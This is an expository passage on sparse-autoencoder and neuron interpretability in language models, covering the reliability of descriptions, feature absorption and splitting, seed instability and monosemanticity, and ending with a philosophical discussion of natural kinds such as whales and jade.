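The choice of text matters even before anyone writes a description. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among Quora questions, these sentences were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

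Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences from four collections of text. The sentences in a set either strongly activated a neuron or a random direction in BERT's activity, or were chosen at random, and the annotators weren't told which. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 for random directions, and only 4 of 29 for random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

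The result for random directions is the most damaging. There is no reason to think a random direction represents anything, yet its strongest examples looked as meaningful as a neuron's. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and share a subject, and a different collection of text will have different sentences there. Annotators also varied in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

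BERT's directions do still carry some stable information. For 1.9 per cent of pairings of a neuron with a common token, far more than chance would produce, the token became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. But looking at ten top sentences from one collection is a poor way to find such regularities.

SAE features are less prone to the problem than random directions because each is inactive on most text, but a description can still fit a feature's strongest activations well and the rest of its activity poorly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores when the test uses only random fragments of text and no top-activating ones, though SAE features still outscored the alternatives. In *Beyond Redundancy*, scores also rise as the test moves to stronger activations.

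### SAEs on transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues asked whether description scores could tell a trained network from one that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Like most language models, these are transformers, which convert each token to a list of numbers, its embedding, and pass it through a series of layers. Heap and colleagues compared five versions:

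- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread;
- a model with the same random replacement, except that it kept the trained embeddings;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that even the same word looked different every time.

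They trained SAEs on the activity of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write and grade descriptions of them. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern.

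Heap and colleagues also published scores for individual features of the largest model. The averages below cover ten features per version, two from each of five layers in the first part of the network.

| Version | Average fuzzing score | Range | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.56 |

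Ten features are too few to establish whether the gap between the first two rows is real, but they do show how well a feature of a randomised network can score. The best one in the table scored 0.969. It responds to the word "record", which matches its description.

Such features are possible because a randomised network still receives ordinary text. The same word gets the same embedding each time, and any particular word is rare. Suppose a layer's input is a sum of a few directions from a large set, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the strengths z equal to zero. Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights, W, gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …. This changes the directions but not the strengths, most of which are still zero, so an SAE may be able to recover them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with these steps could preserve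 this sparse structure or even increase it, but they did not establish which effect explains the Pythia results.

A feature can match a human category well because of the data, even if the network under study has not formed a concept of its own. People wrote the text in words, and the tokenizer splits it into words and fragments before the first layer processes it. The models that describe and grade features also learned from human text, so they easily recognise a feature that responds to one word.

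The score is defensible as a measure of how well a description fits. The "record" feature responds to one word and its description identifies that word, so by most definitions the feature is monosemantic. But this defence doesn't help researchers who use the score as evidence that they have found something the network learned.

Another reply is that the result depends on the network. Heap and colleagues note that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one in earlier work by Bricken and colleagues. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, randomised versions of small models also scored relatively poorly, but the gap narrowed in larger models. They tested one family of models with one describer, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

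Other measurements do separate trained networks from randomised ones. Token entropy, in the last column of the table, is low when a feature responds to one token and high when it responds to many. It rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the randomised ones. Some features in the trained networks had both high entropy and a good description score, which suggests that they respond to a meaning shared by different words. High entropy alone doesn't indicate meaning, since the control had the highest entropy of all. Intervening on a feature, as with the Arabic feature, can also separate the networks, because a randomised network's predictions are already useless and removing a feature can't make them worse. Researchers have also used random weights as a control for protein models.

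Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to the SAE instead of the network. They left the language model, Gemma 2 2B, intact and either fixed parts of the SAE at random values or let its directions move only a limited distance from a random start. Feature descriptions for these restricted SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

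The restrictions still left the SAEs considerable room to learn. An SAE with fixed directions can learn when to activate each feature. When the directions could move a limited amount, each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that description scores depend little on the SAE's exact directions than that its features are random.

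Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data are a clearer warning, because they built the activity from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mostly the common ones, although these SAEs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity.

### Several descriptions for one feature

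The usual pipeline asks for a single description, which makes it easy to miss that a unit responds to several concepts. Kopf and colleagues designed PRISM to allow several descriptions. For each unit, it samples 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent of activations and uses a sentence-embedding model to group them by meaning into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most active passages. The more the five descriptions differ, the more polysemantic the unit is considered to be.

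Kopf and colleagues' main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI's earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. In a presentation of the work, they say that standard methods create an "illusion of monosemanticity". They don't estimate how many units previously judged monosemantic would no longer count as such under PRISM.

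PRISM can make a neuron look more varied than it is. It always makes five clusters, and its embedding model groups passages by their overall meaning, which may have little to do with what activated the neuron. A neuron that responded only to the word "a" could have clusters about cooking, law and sport, and the descriptions might mention those subjects. The descriptions do not always vary, though. For one neuron, nearly all five mentioned units of time. In a very small but encouraging test, one co-author described and rated six units without seeing the model's descriptions, and the ratings correlated highly with PRISM's scores.

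To check the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues generated new text to fit each one and measured whether the unit was more active on it than on ordinary text. A score of 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for the single descriptions from Bills and colleagues' method. Part of this advantage comes from having five attempts, since the best of five still scored 0.65 when Kopf and colleagues shuffled descriptions between neurons. The substantial improvement from 0.65 to 0.85 is a fairer measure of what the descriptions contribute.

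SAE features showed no such improvement. The best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Gemma 2. The method in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), which also uses a feature's effect on the model's output, scored 0.57 and 0.58 with a single description. PRISM's descriptions of each Gemma feature were also the most similar to one another, so these features may have mixed fewer concepts.

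### How far labellers agree

If a description captures what a feature stands for, its score should not depend much on which model wrote it or which examples that model was shown. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this by changing one part of the pipeline at a time and scoring the same features again. They studied whether scores are consistent (reliability) and left open whether the scores measure interpretability at all (validity). They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. They regard values below 0.5 as poor and values above 0.75 as good. In each cell below, the first figure is for the language model Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

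| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Describer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Collection of text | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Detection scores changed much less when a different model wrote the descriptions than when different passages were drawn from the same collection. Differences between collections are harder to interpret, because a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11 per cent of the variation, although such scores are often used to compare SAE types.

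Fuzzing, the main test Heap and colleagues used, was unreliable throughout, which is a reason for caution about their scores for single features. Their averages over 100 features are less of a concern, since van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores were mostly stable even when the ranking of individual features changed.

Scores can also stay stable while the descriptions differ. *SAGE* (2025) reports that different language models often explain the same feature differently. Some of this variation may reflect ability, because *FADE* (2025) found that more capable models wrote better descriptions by nearly all its measures. It also found that the narrower features of larger SAEs were harder to describe accurately.

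How closely people and language models agree depends heavily on the question, and they agree most when both only have to follow the pipeline. In *C²R* (2026), three people wrote descriptions and made predictions for 30 features. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3 per cent of the time, but the resulting scores correlated less closely, at 0.74. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 gave correlations above 0.81, although two models from one company may share biases.

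For judgements about categories, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people judged interpretations of 40 features. They agreed on whether an interpretation was plausible enough to pass with a kappa of 0.83, and an automated score matched one person's decisions on 38 of the 40 features and the other's on 37. They agreed less on the finer question of which relation label to assign each feature, with a kappa of 0.58.

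*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) used GPT-4 to sort features into types such as semantic and syntactic. Two graduate students in computational linguistics then checked 500 features per layer and reclassified 11 per cent of those that GPT-4 had labelled semantic. Agreement (kappa) was 0.81 overall and lowest, at 0.58, for the "other" category, which included the uninterpretable features.

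Language models can also accept too many features. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and the model Qwen3-235B judged which of 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists accepted 138 after discussing their disagreements, and the model accepted 286, including 103 of the psychologists' 138. The model thus found 75 per cent of the features that the psychologists accepted, but they agreed with only 36 per cent of its selections. These counts imply a kappa of about 0.31.

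GPT-4o-mini did better in *Less is Enough* (2026), which asked it to pick out features relevant to detecting toxic language. Two annotators agreed that 84 per cent of its choices were relevant and that 5 per cent were not, leaving 11 per cent unclear. They checked only features that the model had chosen, so these figures don't measure how many relevant ones it missed.

Experts disagree among themselves too. Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to assess descriptions of features from Gemma 2 9B. Each labelled about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to all 16,384. On these extended judgements, each researcher rated between 45 and 51 per cent of the features as well explained. The totals were similar, but the researchers disagreed about individual features, with kappa between pairs ranging from 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how strictly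 they judged whether a feature had a clear meaning or was just noise.

Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with a rule based only on automated scores. They compared both with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The rule classified 58 per cent of the noisy features as well explained and only 10 per cent as noisy, while the experts correctly identified between 67 and 87 per cent. But the rule was lenient, since it could pass a feature with an average score just over 0.35, when guessing would give 0.5.

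## First-letter features in language models

Judges will agree that "short" starts with S, even if they disagree about whether "citation omitted" fits the word "missing". A simple program can sort a model's whole vocabulary by first letter without error. So if a feature seems to stand for one letter but misses some words that start with it, vague or incomplete categories can't be the reason.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built a test on first letters. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, such as "dog", for which the model should answer "D". A language model receives a token as one item, not as a string of letters, so it has to learn spelling indirectly, but Gemma did well on tokens of all lengths.

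For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activity at the new word. A probe is a simple classifier that finds the direction that best separates labelled examples, here tokens that start with the letter and tokens that don't. They then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, for the feature closest to each probe's direction. Most letters had one or two features that clearly stood out, but no SAE's features identified first letters as well as the probes did. The letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few features active on each token, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

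### A feature for S that misses "short"

One SAE for an early layer of Gemma has a feature that looks like a detector for tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A feature that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word is active instead.

This "short" feature also carries information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S feature's, but its activation is about five times as large. It therefore contributes a similar amount to the S feature along the probe's direction.

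Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by switching off features one at a time and measuring how far the model's preference for "S" over the other letters fell. On the word "short", the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed only the part of its direction that lay along the probe's, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The model was using the probe's S direction, which the SAE had assigned on this word to a feature that seems to be about something else.

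Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some members of its category because a more specific feature includes the general feature's direction and activates in its place. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on some of those words. Someone who looked only at the feature's strongest examples would see words that start with S and have no reason to suspect that it misses any.

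### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption can lower an SAE's training loss whenever one property always comes with another. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as a direction s, and the word "short" as a direction w at right angles to it, each with strength 1. Its activity is then s + w on "short" and s on every other S word. Two features can rebuild this activity perfectly in either of two ways:

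| | General feature | Specific feature | Total strength on "short" | Total strength on other S words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | s, active on all S words | w, active on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Full absorption | s, active on all S words except "short" | s + w, active on "short" | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability of "short" and q the probability of any other S word. The average total strength, which the sparsity penalty keeps down, is 2p + q without absorption and p + q with it. Chanin and colleagues also consider intermediate cases, in which the specific feature takes over a fraction δ of the general direction. The average is then

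p(2 − δ) + q

which falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Many SAEs must keep every direction at length 1, which raises the strength of the combined feature from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. That is still less than 2.

The proof compares dictionaries of one particular form, so it doesn't show that training will find the absorbed version. To check, Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial activity made from four known directions. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second could appear only alongside the first, the SAE's feature for the first stayed inactive whenever the second was present. The experimenters had put the first direction into those examples, so the failure to detect it came entirely from the SAE.

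Absorption was only partial when the strength of the general direction varied: its feature stayed weakly active when the specific direction was also present, at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in one example. Absorption was also partial when the specific direction appeared without the general one 5 per cent of the time, with the general feature active at 0.67. SAEs that limit the number of active features, instead of penalizing their strengths, also showed absorption, because leaving out the general feature allows another to be active.

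### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main features. They counted such a token as absorbed if one other feature pointed partly in the probe's direction and affected the model's answer far more than any other. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe correctly assigned to the letter. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates a later version of the score with an example in which other features absorb three of the ten words that a feature for S should detect, a rate of 30 per cent.

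Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some they trained on two other language models. Rates varied widely between letters and were higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. These rates are probably underestimates, because the count excludes cases where several features share the letter's direction or the main feature is still weakly active. The benchmark in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes partial absorption.

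Zhang, Lin and colleagues returned to the task in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and about 169,000 tokens. In one SAE, the S feature missed 682 tokens that start with S, and a feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them (45 per cent). Absorption can also be spread across many features for words or stems, each accounting for about 1 per cent of the misses. Across SAEs, the absorption rate correlated at 0.95 with the misses that another feature took over, but at only 0.15 with misses overall. A letter feature's low recall alone is therefore poor evidence of absorption.

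### Whether the features stand for first letters at all

Zhang and colleagues also question whether the general features represent first letters. For each letter, they considered the SAE features that were active on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens, and took the one active on the fewest tokens overall. This feature closely matched the letter in only 5 per cent of the combinations of SAE and letter. The feature for B, for instance, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". They suggest "the letter near the start" as a rough description, but no description they tried fitted well. One rule for the B feature scored 0.93 on a held-out test but had an F1 of only 0.55 over the whole vocabulary.

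The "st" feature was similarly broad, since it also responded to "estanding". Nearly all the absorbing features shared some tokens with the letter's feature, but neither feature's tokens were a subset of the other's. About half of the absorbing features' tokens didn't start with the letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts, rather than a specific concept taking members from a general one.

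If they are right, some of these mismatches reflect a way of classifying words that differs from the alphabet. But an SAE feature is not necessarily one of the network's concepts. Gemma can name first letters reliably, and Chanin and colleagues' probes recovered them from its activity better than any single feature did, so at least part of the mismatch is between the SAE and the network. The selection rule also favours broad features, because it excludes any precise feature that covers less than 70 per cent of a letter's words. Absorption produces precise features with gaps, so the rule may have excluded some of the best candidates.

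### How features split as dictionaries grow

One of the Gemma SAEs has two features for L, one active on tokens that start with a capital L and the other on tokens that start with a lower-case l. This is feature splitting, in which several narrower features cover what one broad feature might have covered. Unlike absorption, it leaves a pattern that people can easily describe. Chanin and colleagues detect it by checking whether adding one more feature to a classifier raises its F1 by at least 0.03. They don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, since whether one or two features for L would be more useful may depend on the context.

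Splitting can still hide the category the model uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model's behaviour depends on punctuation in general, the larger dictionary no longer has a feature for it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives the right set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller features). They tested completeness and atomicity on SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

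To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature added information if it improved the reconstruction, and duplicated something the smaller SAE already had if it made the reconstruction worse. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information, rather than just describing the same information more coarsely.

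Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, but two must be active each time. With nine features, one for each combination, only one must be active, so sparsity favours a "blue square" feature over separate features for "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE on the directions of a first one, which had 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for rugby included parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Absorption would produce first-letter parts like these, since a feature for one word can take on the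 direction for its first letter.

Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so it is good evidence that many features are compounds but weaker evidence that these parts are their ultimate components.

### Different features from different random seeds

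Even SAEs with the same dictionary size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted two matched features as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both in the weights that detect the feature and in the direction that reconstructs the activity.

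Only 30 per cent of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, compared with 42 per cent for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

Some unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest partner in the other SAE had an unrelated description and scored 0.56. On average, though, features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better scores. In a related result, Hu and colleagues found that their own measure of stability had a correlation of 0.71 with monosemanticity across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE.

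Absorption is probably not the main cause of these differences. The SAEs became more alike with longer training, which increases absorption, and less alike when more features could be active, which reduces it. The type of SAE also matters. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90 per cent of features were shared between seeds, but they used smaller dictionaries and SAEs that penalize the strength of features instead of limiting how many are active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features the model truly uses.

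### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a unique set of features may exist even though different SAEs find different features. They assume that a network's activity is a sum of directions from a large set, with only a few active at once. They prove that if all combinations of directions can occur, any smaller dictionary that describes the activity exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input.

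An SAE smaller than this ideal dictionary should still recover the most common directions, and larger SAEs should add rarer directions without losing the common ones. Suppose someone always sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for the pair. To mention a tree alone, they then need a second word to cancel the pavement, so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient in the long run.

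Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into embeddings. About 70 per cent of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. For a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, the overlap was at most 15 per cent.

These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2 per cent of the largest dictionary, and the theory predicts agreement only on common features. Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap in larger dictionaries. The studies also used different kinds of model, so Peng and colleagues' result may not apply to the token-by-token activity that most SAEs for language models describe.

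Their clearest example again involves a first letter. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature caught at least 88 per cent of the words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature still caught every "ah" word but only 24 per cent of the "ab" words, 34 per cent of the "ap" words and 39 per cent of the "as" words. Three separate features now caught most of the rest. In the largest SAEs, a feature for all words beginning with "a" reappeared.

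The largest SAEs also allowed 128 active features, compared with 32 in the smaller ones, so dictionary size may not explain the recovery. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller SAEs too, the loss at intermediate sizes disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active features.

Peng and colleagues' theory also avoids full absorption by allowing the specific property to be stronger than the general feature. Absorption subtracts the specific property's strength from the general feature's, and a feature's strength can't be negative, so the subtraction can't always work under this assumption. Chanin and colleagues' proof assumes that both strengths are always 1, so the result is exactly zero. It is an empirical question which assumption is closer to the truth for first letters.

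However, loosening the limit can also make individual features worse. In Chanin and colleagues' results, letter features had better recall but worse precision in SAEs with more active features. Zhang and colleagues found that the probability that the general feature was active alongside the specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99 as more features were active, but by the last stage the features had become polysemantic.

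### Five criteria for monosemanticity

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that monosemanticity is an underspecified goal because researchers use five criteria for it that can give different results for the same unit. The S feature and the "short" feature illustrate the problem.

| Criterion | S feature | "Short" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active on a coherent set of inputs | Largely | Yes, variants of one word |
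| Reliably detects a particular concept | No, it misses "short" | Apparently |
| Has a short description in words | Yes | Yes |
| Plays a single causal role | Possibly | Probably not |
| Doesn't split into smaller components | Unclear, since L split by case | No, it contains part of the S direction |

According to the paper, some of the criteria provide inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity, while others identify properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. The paper holds that monosemanticity itself consists only of the two conditions in its definition. The causal condition is that the unit stands for a single variable that the model uses. The other is that splitting the unit would explain nothing more at the chosen grain.

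A score based on labels would rate the "short" feature, which responds to one word, above the S feature, which misses some words that start with S. The causal condition reverses that ranking. The intervention showed that the "short" feature supplies the word's first letter, and it presumably also contributes to the word's meaning, although Chanin and colleagues didn't test that. If it does, the feature carries two variables with different effects on the model's output.

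The S feature is harder to classify. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the feature for a word's true first letter and turning on the feature for another letter. In the best SAEs this often worked, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. The letter features therefore affect the answer but don't carry the whole variable. The S feature may pass if "map onto a single variable" means only that it must carry nothing else. If it must also carry that variable wherever the model uses it, it fails because it doesn't do so for "short".

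Whether a feature meets the condition about decomposition depends on what needs explaining. In Chanin and colleagues' task, the correct answer is always a capital letter, so the answer for both "lion" and "Lion" is "L". Splitting the L feature by case doesn't help explain that behaviour, but it could help explain how the model recognises names or the beginnings of sentences, where capitals matter. The same L feature could therefore be monosemantic for one purpose and not for another.

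### Who chooses the behaviour and the grain

Judging features by causal tests instead of labels makes the result depend largely on the model's computation rather than on people's judgement, but people still choose which behaviour to test. Chanin and colleagues chose naming a word's first letter, and measured it by comparing the model's score for the correct letter with its average score for the other letters. They also had to choose where to intervene. By about layer 18, Gemma has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will write its answer, so switching off a feature at the word's position after that layer has little effect. A test there would seem to show that the feature has no causal role in the task, even if it still represented the letter.

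*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* accepts that someone has to choose how fine-grained the categories should be, and includes that choice in its definition of monosemanticity. It also calls for better norms for reporting claims about monosemanticity. These steps make the choice visible but don't provide a rule for making it.

The essay *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* argues that no such rule is possible. Any causal analysis starts from variables that somebody has defined, it says, and the number of possible definitions is enormous. Researchers can at best state a "subjective but reproducible" set of variables and test claims about them. Lewis Smith's essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* finds a similar difficulty in monosemanticity. It states the usual assumption as the theory that every variable a network represents has a single meaning in a good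 description, but says that this is hard to make precise.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that causal inference specifies what makes a mapping from a model's activity to higher-level variables valid, and what data or assumptions a researcher needs to show that it is valid.

The first-letter experiments support a limited version of this claim. Chanin and colleagues chose the variable "starts with S", but the intervention could still have shown that their explanation was wrong. It would have been wrong, however natural the category seemed, if removing the S direction from the "short" feature had left the feature's effect on the answer unchanged. The same test could count against a category invented only for convenience, such as "starts with S or has seven letters", if no single direction in the model's activity had the predicted effect.

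## Natural kinds and the examples of whales, jade and grue

"Starts with S or has seven letters" seems a poor category even before anyone tests it on a network, and philosophers have tried to explain why. Many think some categories are natural kinds, which support prediction and explanation because of how the world is, not only because people adopted them. The chemical elements are a standard example. A feature that cuts across natural kinds may well be a mixture, but a mismatch with a purely conventional taxonomy is much weaker evidence of one.

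### Whether whale oil was fish oil

In December 1818, a New York court had to decide whether a law on the inspection of fish oil applied to whale oil. In the case, Maurice v. Judd, the fish oil inspector, James Maurice, won against Samuel Judd. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Judd asked for a new trial while the state legislature was considering another fish oil bill, and the judge waited for the outcome. The legislature limited inspection to fish liver oil, although no one had learned anything new about whales. The judge took the new law as implicit confirmation that the old one had covered whale oil, and refused Judd's request.

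In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher John Dupré disputes the common view today that the court was wrong because science has discovered that whales are mammals. He argues that neither "whale" nor "fish" is really a scientific term. Biologists divide the order Cetacea into toothed and baleen whales. Toothed whales are more closely related to dolphins than to baleen whales, so a category of whales that leaves out dolphins has no basis in ancestry. In ordinary speech, people call a cetacean a whale mostly because of its size.

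"Fish" is no better, since a shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey. Dictionaries mention gills and cold blood, but some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the water, and one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. Defining fish by ancestry would not exclude whales either, since a group containing all descendants of the last common ancestor of sharks and salmon would include whales and people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this point in a 2021 thread that *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes.

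Dupré once argued that whales were fish. He now accepts that they aren't, but only because nearly all educated speakers refuse to call them fish. He thinks the discovery that whales are mammals doesn't settle the matter, because a language could classify some mammals as fish. Everyday and scientific categories serve different purposes, and the everyday ones may be just as real.

Dupré (2025), in *Disorder*, calls this position promiscuous realism. Carpenters, for example, use "cedar" for woods from true cedars, a juniper and a cypress, all of which resist rot. Biologists use more than two dozen definitions of a species, some based on ancestry and others on ecology, physiology or genetics. Dupré sees no reason to expect any one definition to serve every purpose.

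On this view, both purity scores for the whale-and-fish feature can be correct, because each is measured against a different real taxonomy. But not every category is acceptable. Dupré says that real kinds reflect properties their members truly have and often help predict how those members will behave. A carpenter, for example, can rely on cedar to resist rot.

Someone who accepts that classification depends on interests can still reject a category. Henry Taylor (2019) argues that a bear from Alaska's ABC islands correctly belongs to more than one species, because biologists have different explanatory interests. But he would drop "fish" from both biology and everyday classification. Robert A. Wilson points out that promiscuous realism and the traditional belief that each kind has an essence can't both be true, but they could both be false. Dupré's evidence that fish have no essence therefore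 doesn't prove that "fish" is a real kind.

### One word for two minerals

Jade turned out to be two quite different minerals. Hilary Putnam explains in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that the word applies both to jadeite, a combination of sodium and aluminium, and to nephrite, which consists of calcium, magnesium and iron. The two structures produce the same texture.

Putnam held that people normally use a word such as "gold" for whatever shares the hidden structure of the usual samples, even if nobody yet knows what that structure is. He imagined a metal that passed every test for gold available to Archimedes but would have separated into two metals when melted. If Archimedes had seen this happen, he would have begun to doubt that the metal was gold. Putnam also allowed that the importance of a property depends on people's interests, and that some words apply to things with no common hidden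 structure, such as diseases whose typical cases share only their symptoms.

Dupré objects that hidden structure is a poor guide to classifying living things. Putnam had suggested that a lemon's genetic structure makes it a lemon. But the Meyer lemon is a cross between a citron and a hybrid of a mandarin and a pomelo, so the fruits people call lemons don't all have the same genetic structure.

Jaegwon Kim, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), used jade to explain why a mixed category supports prediction poorly. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but records show that every piece was jadeite. These observations are strong evidence that jadeite is green, but they are no evidence about nephrite, the other mineral called jade. "Jade is green" is therefore not projectible, meaning that finding green pieces of jade doesn't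 give good reason to expect the next piece to be green.

Kim adds that if mixed categories were projectible, evidence would be far too easy to obtain. Applied to whales, his argument has three steps:

1. Many observations of whales breathing air support "all whales breathe air".
2. Every one of those whales is also an instance of "everything that is a whale or a cod breathes air", so the observations would support that too.
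3. This second generalisation implies that all cod breathe air, so observations of whales alone would support a claim about cod.

Bricken and colleagues imagined a neuron that responds to contexts A and B. This neuron is like jade, because someone who knows the correct next word in context A has learned nothing about the correct next word in context B.

A description containing "or" doesn't always indicate a mixture of kinds, though. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but green African emeralds are evidence about emeralds from elsewhere, because the two groups are alike in the relevant way. Similarly, PRISM's five descriptions of a unit could divide up one kind, as "African" and "non-African" do, or list several unrelated kinds.

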